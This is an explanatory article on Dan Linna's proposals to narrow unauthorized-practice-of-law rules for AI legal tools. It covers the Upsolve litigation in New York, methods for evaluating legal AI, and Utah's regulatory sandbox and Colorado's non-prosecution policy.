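# Dan Linna on regulating AI in legal services and reforming unauthorized-practice rules

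## What do unauthorized-practice rules forbid, and why does Dan Linna want them narrowed?

Every US state reserves some kinds of legal help for licensed lawyers. Anyone else who gives that help commits the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) and in some states can go to prison for it. Bar associations, which represent lawyers, pushed for these rules in the early twentieth century, arguing that untrained advisers misled and harmed the public. Software now answers legal questions in plain language, often for free. Lawyers, judges and legislators disagree about whether the rules do or should cover this software.

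Dan Linna, who teaches law and computer science at Northwestern University in Illinois, wants the rules narrowed. He worked as a software developer, IT consultant and IT manager before becoming a lawyer. He was then a litigator and equity partner at the law firm Honigman, where he also practised commercial, privacy and security law. According to his Northwestern Pritzker School of Law faculty profile, *Daniel W. Linna Jr*, he joined Michigan State University's law school in 2014 and Northwestern as a visiting professor in 2018. He now directs Northwestern's law and technology initiatives and holds a joint appointment in its law and engineering schools.

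### Legal information and legal advice

A state's highest court usually has the final say over who may practise law there, though it may leave daily regulation to the state bar, and the legislature often adds statutes. *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a National Center for State Courts policy paper that argues for reform, shows that the rules vary considerably between states. In Alaska, people break the rule only if they pass themselves off as attorneys and then represent someone in court, or give legal advice or draft legal documents for pay. Georgia forbids any person or corporation other than a licensed lawyer to furnish "legal services or advice". California bars unlicensed practice, but its statute doesn't define practice, so its courts have had to define it case by case.

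Most states distinguish legal information from legal advice and allow only lawyers to give advice. Information explains what the law is or how a procedure works, while advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends what to do. For example, a leaflet on how evictions proceed is information, but telling a tenant that the landlord served the notice wrongly, and that the tenant should say so in court, is advice.

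Software fits this scheme badly because a program, unlike a leaflet, can ask questions and change its output to suit the answers. One example is Rentervention, a chatbot for Illinois tenants that Linna's students have helped improve. Linna described it to Smith in *Professor Daniel Linna on Chatbots, Innovation Labs*, an interview for the legal-software company Everlaw. The tenant types in a problem in ordinary words, the system sorts it into a category, and fixed rules then gather the facts and produce an outcome. Each rule on its own is information, but the outcome the tenant reads looks a lot like law applied to that tenant's facts.

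With a large language model such as ChatGPT, nobody even writes the questions beforehand. Riehl (2024), in *A profession at the crossroads*, asked whether the distinction still makes sense and noted that Minnesota and many other states prohibit both giving legal advice and preparing legal documents. A Texas statute addresses part of the problem by exempting software that carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for an attorney. Elsewhere the question is reaching the courts. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence.

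### Upsolve's case in New York

The clearest recent example of how far the rules reach concerns debt-collection lawsuits in New York and does not involve AI. These suits make up about a quarter of the lawsuits in the state's courts. According to the Second Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York, defendants in 70 to 90 percent of them never respond and lose by default, and many of the claims are for money the defendant does not owe. A default can lead to garnished wages or a seized bank account.

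To help defendants, New York has offered a one-page answer form with boxes to tick since at least 2015. But some of the boxes concern laches (unreasonable delay in suing) or a creditor's failure to mitigate damages, and a defendant without legal training may not know which apply.

Upsolve, a nonprofit that began with an app for people filing for bankruptcy, proposed to train volunteers as "Justice Advocates". One would be John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners already brought him their legal problems. An advocate would first decide whether the programme suited the person, then advise on whether to answer the lawsuit, which of the form's 24 boxes to tick, and where to file it. Advocates would give this advice for free, following a guide that lawyers and law professors had helped design. They would not draft pleadings or appear in court.

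All of this was illegal, as both sides agreed. New York's courts define practising law to include giving advice "directed to particular clients", even if the advice is free and the form is simple. So Upsolve sued in January 2022, before opening the programme, and argued that the First Amendment protected the advice as speech. In May 2022 Judge Paul Crotty agreed and barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the rules against Upsolve. He reasoned that the rules regulate speech based on its content, which triggers strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass.

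The Second Circuit undid that order in September 2025. It accepted that legal advice is speech but called the rules content neutral because they apply to anyone who advises a client, on any side and with any message. Content-neutral rules face an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In early March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan applied this test and dismissed the suit. On 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to review the Second Circuit's decision. Upsolve has since appealed the dismissal to the Second Circuit.

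The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints a passage of Kaplan's opinion that bears directly on software. Kaplan wrote that Upsolve remains free to post its whole training guide online, including the advice on when to raise each defence, but may not advise a specific person about that person's case. A volunteer who goes through the guide with a defendant therefore risks prosecution. A chatbot loaded with the same guide falls somewhere between publishing the guide and advising a person, and Kaplan had no reason in this case to say where.

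### Linna's argument to the Illinois legislature

Linna made his case against unauthorized-practice rules on 2 November 2023, at a hearing on AI before two committees of the Illinois House. He mainly argued that AI policy should pursue benefits as well as limit risks, and he spent only a few sentences on the rules.

Linna's argument in the testimony begins with the access-to-justice gap, the share of people with civil legal problems who get no help or too little. The testimony gives no figure for it. Four years earlier, on Legal Talk Network's podcast episode *Re-Regulating Lawyers* (2019), Linna had put it at about 80% of the poor and about half the middle class. The National Center for State Courts cites more recent surveys that measure somewhat different things. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, found in 2022 that 74% of low-income households had at least one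 legal issue and that most of them did not seek legal help. A 2021 survey by two research institutes, IAALS and HiiL, found that 66% of the whole population had faced a legal issue within four years, and that people had resolved only 49% of those issues. These surveys support Linna's general point better than his 80% figure, because an unresolved problem is not necessarily one for which the person couldn't get a lawyer.

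Linna then argued that software can supply some of the missing help. He gave Rentervention as the example and mentioned a randomized trial he had helped run that simulated its use. He said such tools can help people understand their rights and obligations and enforce their rights, but he did not suggest that a chatbot could replace a lawyer at trial.

Linna called the unauthorized-practice rules "vague, overbroad". An overbroad rule forbids things that ought to be legal. Linna would presumably include the work of Upsolve's volunteers among them, though his testimony does not mention it. When a rule is vague, developers cannot find out beforehand whether a product is legal, and those who want to sell nationwide face that problem under every state's law. Linna told the committees that the rules "obstruct innovation" and keep useful tools from the public. He would replace them with a requirement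 that new providers register and accept oversight.

Linna also objected that rules on fees and ownership make it hard for lawyers to join technologists in a start-up. Model Rule 5.4, part of the American Bar Association's template for lawyers' conduct, forbids lawyers to share fees with people who are not lawyers. The template binds only where a state adopts it, but nearly every state has some version of this rule, along with a ban on non-lawyers owning or managing a law firm. Another rule, the ban on the corporate practice of law, prevents ordinary companies from hiring lawyers to serve the public. As a result, law firms cannot sell shares to investors or to the engineers who write their software, and the technology companies that can raise capital this way cannot give legal advice.

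Much of this came up on the 2019 podcast, which Linna hosted, but mostly from his guest, Jayne Reardon, then executive director of the Illinois Supreme Court's Commission on Professionalism. She said that UPL rules had "tripped up a lot of companies" and that regulation should protect the public and not "the lawyers' guild". Linna cited the access figures and otherwise talked about quality. He said people liked to pick on LegalZoom, the online document service, but in practice he had also seen problems that other lawyers had caused. He doubted that anyone had good data on how safe or effective lawyers' services are. By 2023 he was making the case against the rules himself.

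### What the rules protect

Kaplan's opinion states the other side well. People facing a lawsuit need advice because they cannot work out the answer alone, which also makes it hard for them to check the advice they get. They may learn that it was wrong only when they lose, and by then they may have permanently lost a defence they failed to raise. Few people face lawsuits often enough to learn from a bad choice of adviser. Licensing checks advisers before they give advice, through education, examinations and a review of character. Kaplan listed incompetence, conflicts of interest and encouragement to mislead the court among the dangers, and judged many of them to be at or near their worst when someone advises a person with a pending lawsuit.

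Some of the experience with software supports the same conclusion. The National Center for State Courts, which supports reform, concedes that few legal AI tools have been rigorously studied and that people without lawyers are filing documents with invented citations. Hickey's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* describes a 2023 suit against DoNotPay, which marketed itself as a robot lawyer. A customer alleged that the legal documents he had paid for were deficient and that some were unusable. The company settled, so no court decided whether he was right.

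Linna answered in his 2023 testimony that "Perfection is not the goal" and that an AI system should be compared with the existing system, which has bias and other problems of its own. In the debt cases, the default rate is at least 70 percent, so a tool that made a fair number of mistakes might still leave most of its users better off than if they had not responded. Linna made a similar argument with Smith about judges' restrictions on AI. He was not keen on people taking ChatGPT's work to court, but he objected to forbidding it to those who have no other help.

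This argument is persuasive where those people are concerned. But a tool open to everyone also draws users who would otherwise have gotten help from a legal-aid office or paid a lawyer, and for them the baseline is higher. It is hard to say how much higher, since Linna himself doubts the data on lawyers. If nobody has measured how well lawyers do, the profession cannot assume that its members would have done better than the software, but Linna also has no benchmark to compare the software against.

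The New York litigation did not supply one either. Kaplan dismissed the case on the pleadings, without hearing evidence, and accepted that the state could have chosen something milder, such as targeted training, but ruled that the choice belongs to New York. In *Amicus Brief*, a summary of their filing for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that supports Upsolve, Shapiro and Burrus say the important question in the new appeal is whether the state must show with evidence that the advice harms anyone. Some evidence ought to exist by now, since Upsolve trained volunteers for years under the 2022 injunction. The Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026), a press release from Upsolve's lawyers, calls the programme successful but gives no count of defaults avoided or of answers that went wrong.

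### Whether the rules are what holds tools back

Linna's testimony asserts without evidence that UPL rules obstruct legal technology, but some evidence does exist. By the time Upsolve sued, it had a training guide, funding, a willing volunteer and a petition from more than a hundred people who wanted the pastor's advice, yet it opened the programme only after the injunction removed the threat of prosecution. Cost or weak demand seems unlikely to explain the delay. LegalZoom's experience in North Carolina is also suggestive. The state pursued the company for UPL, the company responded with an antitrust suit, and the dispute ended only with an agreement, later written into statute, that exempts such services on conditions. *When technology & regulation clash*, by Markovich and Friedman, traces the same kind of conflict from self-help books through LegalZoom to generative AI.

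But the rules have not kept legal software from the public altogether. Upsolve's stalled project relied on people rather than software, and Upsolve's bankruptcy app was already running. LegalZoom is still in business and has partnered with Perplexity, an AI search company. Rentervention serves tenants in Illinois under the same rules that Linna asked the state to change, and people ask ChatGPT about their legal problems.

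Unauthorized-practice (UPL) rules may affect who builds legal AI tools. Prosecutions are rare, according to the National Center for State Courts, and complaints often come from lawyers rather than unhappy clients. New York may be an exception, since the Second Circuit endorsed a finding that the state enforces its rules frequently. Yet UPL is a felony in Texas, punishable by two to ten years in prison, and in many places lawyers and bar associations can bring their own suits. A company the size of OpenAI can bear that risk, but a small firm with a carefully tested eviction tool might not find an investor willing to take it. If so, the rules favour general chatbots over specialized products, which is close to the opposite of what a regulator would want. This is an inference from the penalties, and a survey of founders who gave up would be better evidence.

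Other explanations also have support, some of it from Linna. If most low-income households with a legal problem never look for help, it will be hard to find users for a new tool whatever the law allows. In 2019 Linna spoke of "latent demand" and the need to show the public what legal services can do for them. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, he said on the law firm Seyfarth's podcast, *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, that lawyers cannot say, on evidence, what a good contract or pleading looks like, which makes it harder to build AI that drafts one. Reform abroad has also had limited effect on access to justice, by Reardon's account. Australia began to loosen its ownership rules in the 1990s, and England and Wales followed in about 2007. Reardon told Linna that ethical complaints had not risen, but that the effect on access to justice was "not that dramatic yet". He thought it too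 early to judge, and those reforms concern who may own a law firm more than who may give advice.

If UPL rules are the main obstacle, people in Alaska and Texas should have more and better legal software to choose from than people in Georgia. Comparing these states would be only a rough test, because a developer who sells online may design for the strictest state and offer the same cautious product everywhere.

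## How would a regulator know whether a legal AI tool works?

Two years before he testified in Illinois, Linna proposed a way to get the missing benchmark in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Legal Services* (2021), an article for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. He wrote that lawyers and regulators question whether AI is safe for the public, a concern he called "sometimes disingenuous", and that many states won't loosen their rules without data. But the profession has no agreed method for producing that data. Each lawyer decides how to do a task and few measure the results, so nobody can show whether a tool does the task better or worse than a lawyer.

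Linna proposed starting with effectiveness evaluation, which tests whether a tool does its legal task well enough compared with a stated baseline, such as human work. He wanted developers and users to test the tool from first design through maintenance. He also expected the tests to catch problems that people usually discuss as ethics. His example was *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru exposed bias in facial-analysis software by measuring its performance separately for different groups. A regulator could similarly compare a tenant chatbot's answers to questions in fluent and in broken English.

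Linna would first test whether a tool does its task, because one that fails has little value. He thought a tool that works could still be unacceptable. For example, people may welcome facial analysis that helps a blind person recognize friends but object when a government uses it for surveillance.

### Document review, the model case

Linna's main example of testing done well comes from technology-assisted review (TAR), which lawyers use in lawsuits between companies. During discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute, even an ordinary business case can involve millions of pages. Law firms used to have teams of junior lawyers, and later cheaper contract lawyers, read them. TAR replaces much of this reading. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from those examples to sort the rest.

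In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began testing such software through the TREC Legal Track, using two measures. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the tool finds, and precision is the share of the documents it flags that are relevant. A tool can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, but its precision will be very low and someone will have to read every document. A very cautious tool flags few irrelevant documents but misses relevant ones, so the other side never sees some of the evidence.

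Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack then compared TAR with human reviewers and found that certain systems did better. For Linna, the important part was the choice of baseline, because TAR only had to be better than the manual review it would replace, not perfect. Manual review turned out to be a modest standard, since when two people review the same documents, their agreement on which ones are relevant does not exceed about 70 percent. So it would make little sense to reject software for disagreeing with an expert about as often as another expert would.

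Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have since approved TAR, and some judges have required it. Linna thinks it spread quickly largely because of the tests and these judges. Clients would probably have pushed for it anyway because it could save them a lot of money, but judges seem unlikely to have accepted it without some evidence that it found the documents.

But Linna also reported that in 2021 lawyers still had no consensus on what counts as a reasonable TAR process and did not routinely evaluate the tools they used. Grossman and Cormack found that some of the methods on sale were not effective, and they wanted a recognized body to set standards and certify particular products. Good results for some TAR systems had led people to accept TAR in general, including products that nobody had tested. A regulator would make the same mistake by approving eviction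 chatbots as a category because one of them did well in a trial.

### Why other legal tasks are harder to test

Linna calls document review a closed system. The whole collection is available, someone has defined relevance for the case, and a tester can compare both the software's and the human reviewers' choices with the same reference set. Most legal work is an open system. Nobody can assemble every question tenants might ask a chatbot, so a tester has to sample them and may miss an unusual case that causes harm.

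Errors in document review are also easier to excuse, because relevance is a vague concept. Other tasks have right answers, at least in theory. For example, a reviewer can check whether a clause is a choice-of-law clause, which states which jurisdiction's law governs the contract. Linna suggested that these differences may explain why he could find very few public evaluations outside document review. He examined two, both of contract software.

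In the first, from February 2018, the legal-technology company LawGeex compared its own software with 20 lawyers at identifying clauses in five non-disclosure agreements. LawGeex reported 94 percent accuracy for the software and an average of 85 percent for the lawyers. It had told the lawyers to ignore what they knew about the issues and apply its definitions of the clauses, so the test was quite different from ordinary contract review. In a September 2020 workshop draft of the article, Linna criticized the choice of lawyers more bluntly than in the published version, writing that no serious study would hand-pick a small number of participants.

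His other complaint was that LawGeex reported only accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Suppose a set of contracts has 1,000 clauses, 50 of which matter. A tool that flags nothing is right about the other 950, so it is 95 percent accurate, but its recall is zero because it finds none of the 50. A second tool flags 60 clauses, 45 of them correctly. Its recall is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent, and its precision is 45 out of 60, or 75 percent. It makes 20 mistakes (15 false alarms and 5 misses), so its accuracy is 98 percent, only three points higher than that of the tool that flags nothing.

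The second study, which the legal-services company QuisLex published in February 2019, avoided this problem. QuisLex ran ten tools that extract text from contracts and reported recall, precision, accuracy and the F-measure, an average of recall and precision that drops sharply when either is low. It also tested four tools after training them on its own examples, and had one "untrained human" do the same work.

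| Measure | Ten tools, no custom training | Four tools, custom training | Untrained human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58–79% | 35–96% | 65% |
| Precision | 84–99% | 47–100% | 99% |
| F-measure | 72–81% | 41–98% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 29–80% | 35–97% | 79% |

Out of 50 important clauses, the human, with a recall of 65 percent, would miss 17 or 18. The weakest of the ten tools would miss 21 and the strongest 10 or 11. A regulator who demanded perfection would reject the human and every tool, while one who compared the tools with an entry-level worker would approve some of them. However, QuisLex explained little about how it had set up the human test, and an entry-level worker is a lower standard than a lawyer. The variation among the custom-trained tools is perhaps more useful to a regulator, because it suggests that a product's quality can depend heavily on how the buyer sets it up. QuisLex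 did not name the tools, so nobody could use the study to choose a product.

### Evaluation since ChatGPT

Both studies tested software that picks out existing text. A chatbot writes new text, and two good answers to the same question may have almost no sentences in common. Solicitors Journal's *How law firms can truly know if AI works* describes a way to keep using recall and precision. Experts first write down the elements that a good answer must contain. Recall is the share of those elements that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer that is accurate.

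If a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, the experts might require four elements in the answer: the deadline for responding, the defence that the notice was defective, the place to file, and the number of a legal-aid office. If the chatbot makes five statements, four of them true, and covers three of the required elements, its precision is 80 percent and its recall is 75 percent. These scores would be the same whichever element was missing, even though omitting the deadline could lose the tenant the case and omitting the legal-aid number might not. An evaluator would have to weight the elements, which takes legal judgement.

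Marking answers this way is slow, so developers are trying to automate it. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which software splits an answer into small "Legal Data Points" and evaluates each one separately. A regulator can check the software's judgments by having a human expert score the same points. The researchers work for Robin AI, a legal-AI company, and Amazon Web Services, so a regulator would want people who aren't selling a product to repeat the study.

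Commercial interest influences much of the information that reaches buyers. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* praises independent benchmarks and cites one from the testing company Vals.ai, in which Thomson Reuters' own product, CoCounsel, beat other vendors at tasks such as summarizing documents. The result may well be right, but a company is unlikely to advertise a benchmark it lost. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025) calls on lawyers and AI developers to release open materials, which would let outsiders run such tests. National Magazine's *A new playbook for legal AI*, written for Canadian lawyers, still lists a lack of consistent standards among the problems of buying these tools.

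Tests of help for the public are scarcer, and they have to account for people who don't explain their problem clearly. *Getting in the Door* (2024) covers intake, the step at which a legal-aid office finds out what an applicant needs and whether it can help. The researchers tested eight language models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Part of the study used 11 scenarios in which a simulated tenant revealed only a little information at a time, to see whether the model would ask useful follow-up questions. This is closer to real use than an exam question, but 11 scripted tenants is a very small sample. Developers have since released much stronger models, so a regulator who relied on these results today would be judging tools that few tenants still use.

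In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher and Sharifullina (2026) turned the doctrine of unauthorized practice into a benchmark and ran it on 23 chatbot models released since 2023. They recorded whether each model gave substantive legal advice or refused, and whether it referred the user to a lawyer or a legal-aid organization. A regulator can use such a test to find out which chatbots cross the line set by existing rules. The test does not measure the quality of the advice, so a chatbot that refused to help any tenant would still comply.

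Linna thinks much of the difficulty is that lawyers find all kinds of faults in AI output but haven't defined good work themselves. On Seyfarth's podcast, he said academics and companies were doing more evaluation, but there was still a "tremendous" deficit of it. He described five litigators at an expensive firm doing the same thing in five ways, and he suspects evidence would show that much of this variation is error. He also cited research that found some of California's best firms had misspelled the names of cases and judges in their filings, and other research that found a surprising number of contracts had no choice-of-law clause.

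His host, Steve Poor, objected that avoiding errors is only part of quality, since a good brief also depends on style and presentation. Linna replied that lawyers could measure their process, as manufacturers do, and that quality depends partly on what the client wants. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a sound process will catch a misspelled name but may not show whether the brief persuades a judge. Some of the variation between the five litigators may also reflect good judgement about five different cases. These problems matter less for a regulator of consumer tools, because a tenant mostly needs the right deadline, form and defence, and experts can check those even if they disagree about style.

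### Good outputs and good outcomes

The measures described so far test a tool's outputs, but the case for opening the market rests on outcomes for the people who use it. A tenant can get a correct answer from a chatbot and still lose the home. The tenant may not understand the answer, may be too frightened to go to court, or may owe the rent.

Linna's article cites the Legal Services Corporation's performance criteria, which define effectiveness by the results achieved. But the evaluations he presented as examples to follow all measured outputs.

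Studies within legal aid also often do not measure outcomes. Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap* describes a field study that gave 91 legal-aid professionals paid AI tools for at least a month. Ninety percent said their productivity had risen, and a quarter called the increase medium to high. More productive staff could serve more clients, but these figures are self-reported and do not measure how clients fared.

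Rentervention, the Illinois tenant chatbot, would be a natural subject for an outcome study. Pro Bono Net's *In a Battle With Your Landlord?* (2019) reports that three Illinois legal organizations, including the Lawyers' Committee for Better Housing, created the free service. The Columbia Chronicle's *Rentervention connects renters with legal services, virtually* cites a report that only 12 percent of tenants facing eviction had a lawyer, against 81 percent of landlords, so for most tenants the realistic comparison is between the chatbot and no lawyer. The randomized trial that Linna mentioned in his testimony only simulated the chatbot's use, with no real landlord or judge, so it cannot show whether tenants who use the chatbot keep their homes.

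An outcome trial would offer the tool to a random half of the tenants with new eviction cases, then use court records to compare how many in each half appeared and how many had a judgment entered against them. Researchers already run such trials on lawyers. In Access to Justice Lab's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, a podcast episode from Harvard Law School, the economists Aviv Caspi and Charlie Rafkin discuss a randomized trial of whether lawyers make a difference to tenants. An emergency housing fund expired during the trial, which helped them study when a lawyer is most useful. A chatbot trial would also need to record whether tenants could get rental assistance, because good advice may help them more if they can also get help with the rent. J-PAL's *Evaluating AI-Enabled Eviction Prevention for Low-Income Tenants* describes a pilot that will use AI and administrative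 records to direct outreach to tenants at risk, and will evaluate whether this prevents evictions.

Outcome trials take so long that the developer may replace the underlying model before the results arrive. A regulator could reasonably run output tests on every new version and save outcome trials for the main types of tool. Linna has not set out such a scheme, though his call for testing during maintenance suggests something similar.

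### Who would enforce the standards

In 2021 Linna proposed encouraging this through soft law rather than legislation. Soft law includes standards, guidelines and certification schemes that set expectations but that governments do not directly enforce. The bodies that write it can revise it quickly, and it can apply across state borders. Linna also noted that its wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and that some organizations sign up to principles without changing what they do. Principles were already plentiful, as researchers had counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI by the end of 2019.

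Linna proposed tying the standards to lawyers' existing duties to be competent and to supervise the work they delegate. The rules rarely spell out what those duties mean for software. If a respected body published a method for testing contract tools, disciplinary boards and courts could treat its use as part of competence, and states might eventually write it into their conduct rules. A lawyer who relied on an untested tool would then risk professional discipline.

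The 2020 draft goes through other sources of pressure:

- **Buyers.** Corporate legal departments already tell their law firms how to bill and where to store data. They could demand test results too.
- **Funders.** The Legal Services Corporation could make evaluation a condition of its grants.
- **Insurers.** Malpractice insurers could require compliance with the standards, or offer a discount for it.
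- **Liability.** In a lawsuit over harm from an AI tool, compliance could serve as evidence that the provider took reasonable care.
- **Certification.** Independent bodies could audit products and let those that pass carry a "Safe AI" label.

Most of these would work best where the customer is a large company. A corporate legal department can switch vendors, but a tenant using a free chatbot has no such leverage and is unlikely to ask for its recall rate. Funders are the main exception because they could attach conditions to grants for tools built for poor people, though this would affect only tools that depend on those grants.

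Duties on lawyers also do not bind technology companies. If a law firm buys the tool, its lawyers can insist on tests, and the vendor has a reason to comply. When someone asks ChatGPT about an eviction, no lawyer is involved and nobody's licence is at risk. Linna recognized in 2021 that governance would have to cover organizations that serve consumers directly, and he pointed to liability and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Five years later, Escher and Sharifullina concluded that people who rely on chatbots for legal advice have insufficient protections and remedies, and they called on the legal profession to respond. The registration and oversight that Linna proposed in 2023 would cover these companies, but a state would have to impose them by law.

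Leaving the standards to the profession is also risky. Linna belonged to an American Bar Association working group that drafted a resolution urging lawyers and courts to investigate whether an AI tool is fit for its purpose. People outside the group decided not to submit it to the association's policy-making body and asked for a white paper instead. The white paper had not appeared when Linna's article came out. In the draft he doubted that bar organizations would act with the necessary urgency. He also said that if they did act, someone should monitor them to make sure they did not use AI guidelines to protect lawyers from competition.

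A bar could keep out useful AI tools without banning them by choosing what to compare them with. If it required every eviction chatbot to match an experienced housing lawyer, it would keep out a chatbot that fell short of that standard but did much better than no help at all, and it could truthfully say that the chatbot had failed an effectiveness test.

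## What would replace a ban, and what has been learned from Utah and other states?

Linna proposed a replacement for the present rules in one sentence of his 2023 testimony. New providers of legal services would register and accept oversight, which Linna said would protect the public well enough, develop the market and improve access for everyone. He did not define a provider, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to register because people ask ChatGPT about evictions. He also did not say what providers would report or what would get one removed. Elsewhere in the testimony, he said that organizations must be accountable for the AI they build or use, which includes testing it for accuracy and bias, being transparent and carrying out impact assessments. Linna did not link these duties to registration, but a state could make them a condition of it.

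With a simple register, anyone who meets the published conditions can start work, and the regulator steps in if something goes wrong. A regulatory sandbox is more cautious. The regulator reviews each applicant, lets those it approves operate outside some rules for a limited time, and collects data on harms and benefits. The model began in the United Kingdom for experimenting with financial technology, according to IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Inspires Similar Regulatory Initiatives in Canada and other States*, and Utah was the first US state to use it for legal services.

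Linna's published remarks on Utah are brief. In a 2021 article, he cites the state's sandbox as a case where regulators want to learn how to evaluate consumer legal technology, and adds that testing standards would change the debate in states that demand data first. The article came out just over a year after the sandbox opened, too early to judge its results. His 2023 testimony does not mention Utah.

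### How Utah's sandbox works

Utah had to settle the details that Linna left open. Its Supreme Court launched the sandbox in August 2020, at first for two years, and in 2021 extended it to seven. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025) acknowledge in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* that the design comes largely from a model that the research institute IAALS published in 2019. They wrote the evaluation for IAALS, so the institute is judging its own idea, though they report plenty of problems with it.

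A provider applies to the state's Innovation Office by describing its owners and services, listing the rules it wants waived, and assessing the risk to consumers. The provider pays $250, and the people who control or finance it agree to background and credit checks. A committee of volunteers discusses the application at a public meeting and votes on whether to recommend it. The Supreme Court makes the final decision, and as of June 2024 it had not turned down any applicant the committee recommended.

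The office sorts providers by how much a lawyer is involved. It first used four levels of risk and now uses three levels of "innovation", a word its officials thought less negative than "risk".

| Level | Who gives the help | Reports due | Authorized, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers, for example in a firm partly owned by non-lawyers | Every three months | 37 |
| Moderate | Non-lawyers or software, with a Utah lawyer overseeing quality | Monthly | 14 |
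| High | Non-lawyers or software, with little or no lawyer involvement | Monthly | 0 |

An eviction chatbot with no lawyer involved would fall into the high level. Its developer would first receive a provisional authorization, which does not allow it to serve anyone. Two independent lawyers would assess the service, at a cost of $1,000 for each area of law. Once the service opened, the developer would report what each client asked for, received and paid, how the matter ended, and any complaint. After closing 20 to 30 cases, it would pay $2,000 for an audit in which two lawyers separately review redacted files.

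The office regulates three harms to consumers: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise legal rights, and the purchase of a service the client did not need. It investigates when it sees signs of one of these in a complaint or the data. It can put the provider on watch or issue a warning. If it confirms the harm, it recommends a response to the committee, up to suspension or termination. A provider can also be suspended once its data are 15 days overdue.

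### What happened in Utah

By February 2023 the office had received 105 applications. A year later the court had authorized 51 providers, of which 33 had reported data, and they had delivered 76,216 services. Cornett and colleagues found that the office had received 14 complaints, nine of them about one of the three harms. It had also audited three moderate-level providers and found no substantial harm.

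That is about one complaint for every 5,400 services. (The evaluation repeats an official figure of one in 4,011, which would fit 19 complaints rather than 14.) If providers had been obviously harming many clients, more would probably have complained. But complaints are a poor measure of bad advice that clients did not recognize, which is the danger Judge Kaplan emphasized in the Upsolve case. A tenant who loses because an adviser missed a defence may well blame the landlord or the judge.

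The count also has no baseline, because nobody systematically tracks equivalent data for ordinary lawyers. One in 5,400 could be better or worse than a law firm's rate. Utah's rules now require providers to report how each matter ended, but the evaluation had to rely on the office's monthly summaries, which gave totals and complaints. The Utah Supreme Court has acknowledged that complaints do not capture clients' experience well enough and that it has very little data on benefit. Linna had hoped for data that would persuade reluctant states, but these figures are unlikely to do so.

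Utah has no data on AI used without a lawyer. Lawyers and their staff, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved, delivered about four fifths of the services. Non-lawyers and other software delivered the rest, also with a lawyer involved. Cornett and colleagues describe one high-level provider that won authorization but never opened and later withdrew. The Utah Supreme Court's reform committee stated in an interim report, printed in the court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) papers, that no lawyer-free model was ever approved.

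The committee counted three technology companies then in the sandbox, all at the moderate level: LawGeex, the contract-review company whose study Linna had criticized; 1Law, which handles personal injury and other matters; and Rasa Legal, which helps people clear criminal records. Housing dropped out of the published ranking of the most common services in September 2022, so the sandbox offers little evidence on any kind of help for tenants.

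The committee gave two reasons for the lack of AI. The technology was not good enough for complex legal work until about 2025, five years after the launch, and changes to the sandbox discouraged entrepreneurs and investors. In March 2023 the court transferred administration to the Utah State Bar, introduced fees, and began requiring providers to show they would reach underserved people. From September 2024 those people had to be in Utah. The office also temporarily stopped taking applications, and in 2025 the court replaced a fee based partly on revenue with a flat $5,000 a year, which burdens a small start-up more than a large firm.

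One reason for the court's changes, according to the committee, was that some companies from outside Utah had used the relaxed rules to market themselves without clearly helping Utahns. But a developer now faces heavy paperwork for access to one small state, and the process doesn't lead to a permanent licence. The current authorization ends in August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office* page.

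The committee's working group on law-firm ownership is now considering registration and reporting in place of vetting. This is close to Linna's proposal, although it concerns firms with non-lawyer owners, not AI. Utah's experience suggests that a register would cost less to run than a sandbox but would still not be cheap. The committee found that vetting applicants was expensive, but that tracking complaints and data also took a lot of staff and money. With a register, the state would no longer pay for vetting but would still pay for most of the tracking, unless it settled for very little oversight.

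### Exemptions for software

Ontario, British Columbia, Alberta and Manitoba have followed Utah in running legal sandboxes, and in 2024 a Minnesota State Bar Association working group recommended one specifically for large language models. More recently, though, US regulators have become interested in the simpler approach of leaving software alone if it meets certain conditions.

Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the state's unauthorized-practice rules, adopted a non-prosecution policy in September 2025. The office will generally not bring a case against a developer if a lawyer supervises the tool or checks its quality, the developer makes clear that it is not a lawyer and explains its privacy practices, and users acknowledge the limits of the service. A developer loses this protection if there is evidence of deception or harm to consumers. According to IAALS's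 *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety*, the policy excludes matters involving incarceration, juvenile detention, safety or custody, and will run for three years before an evaluation.

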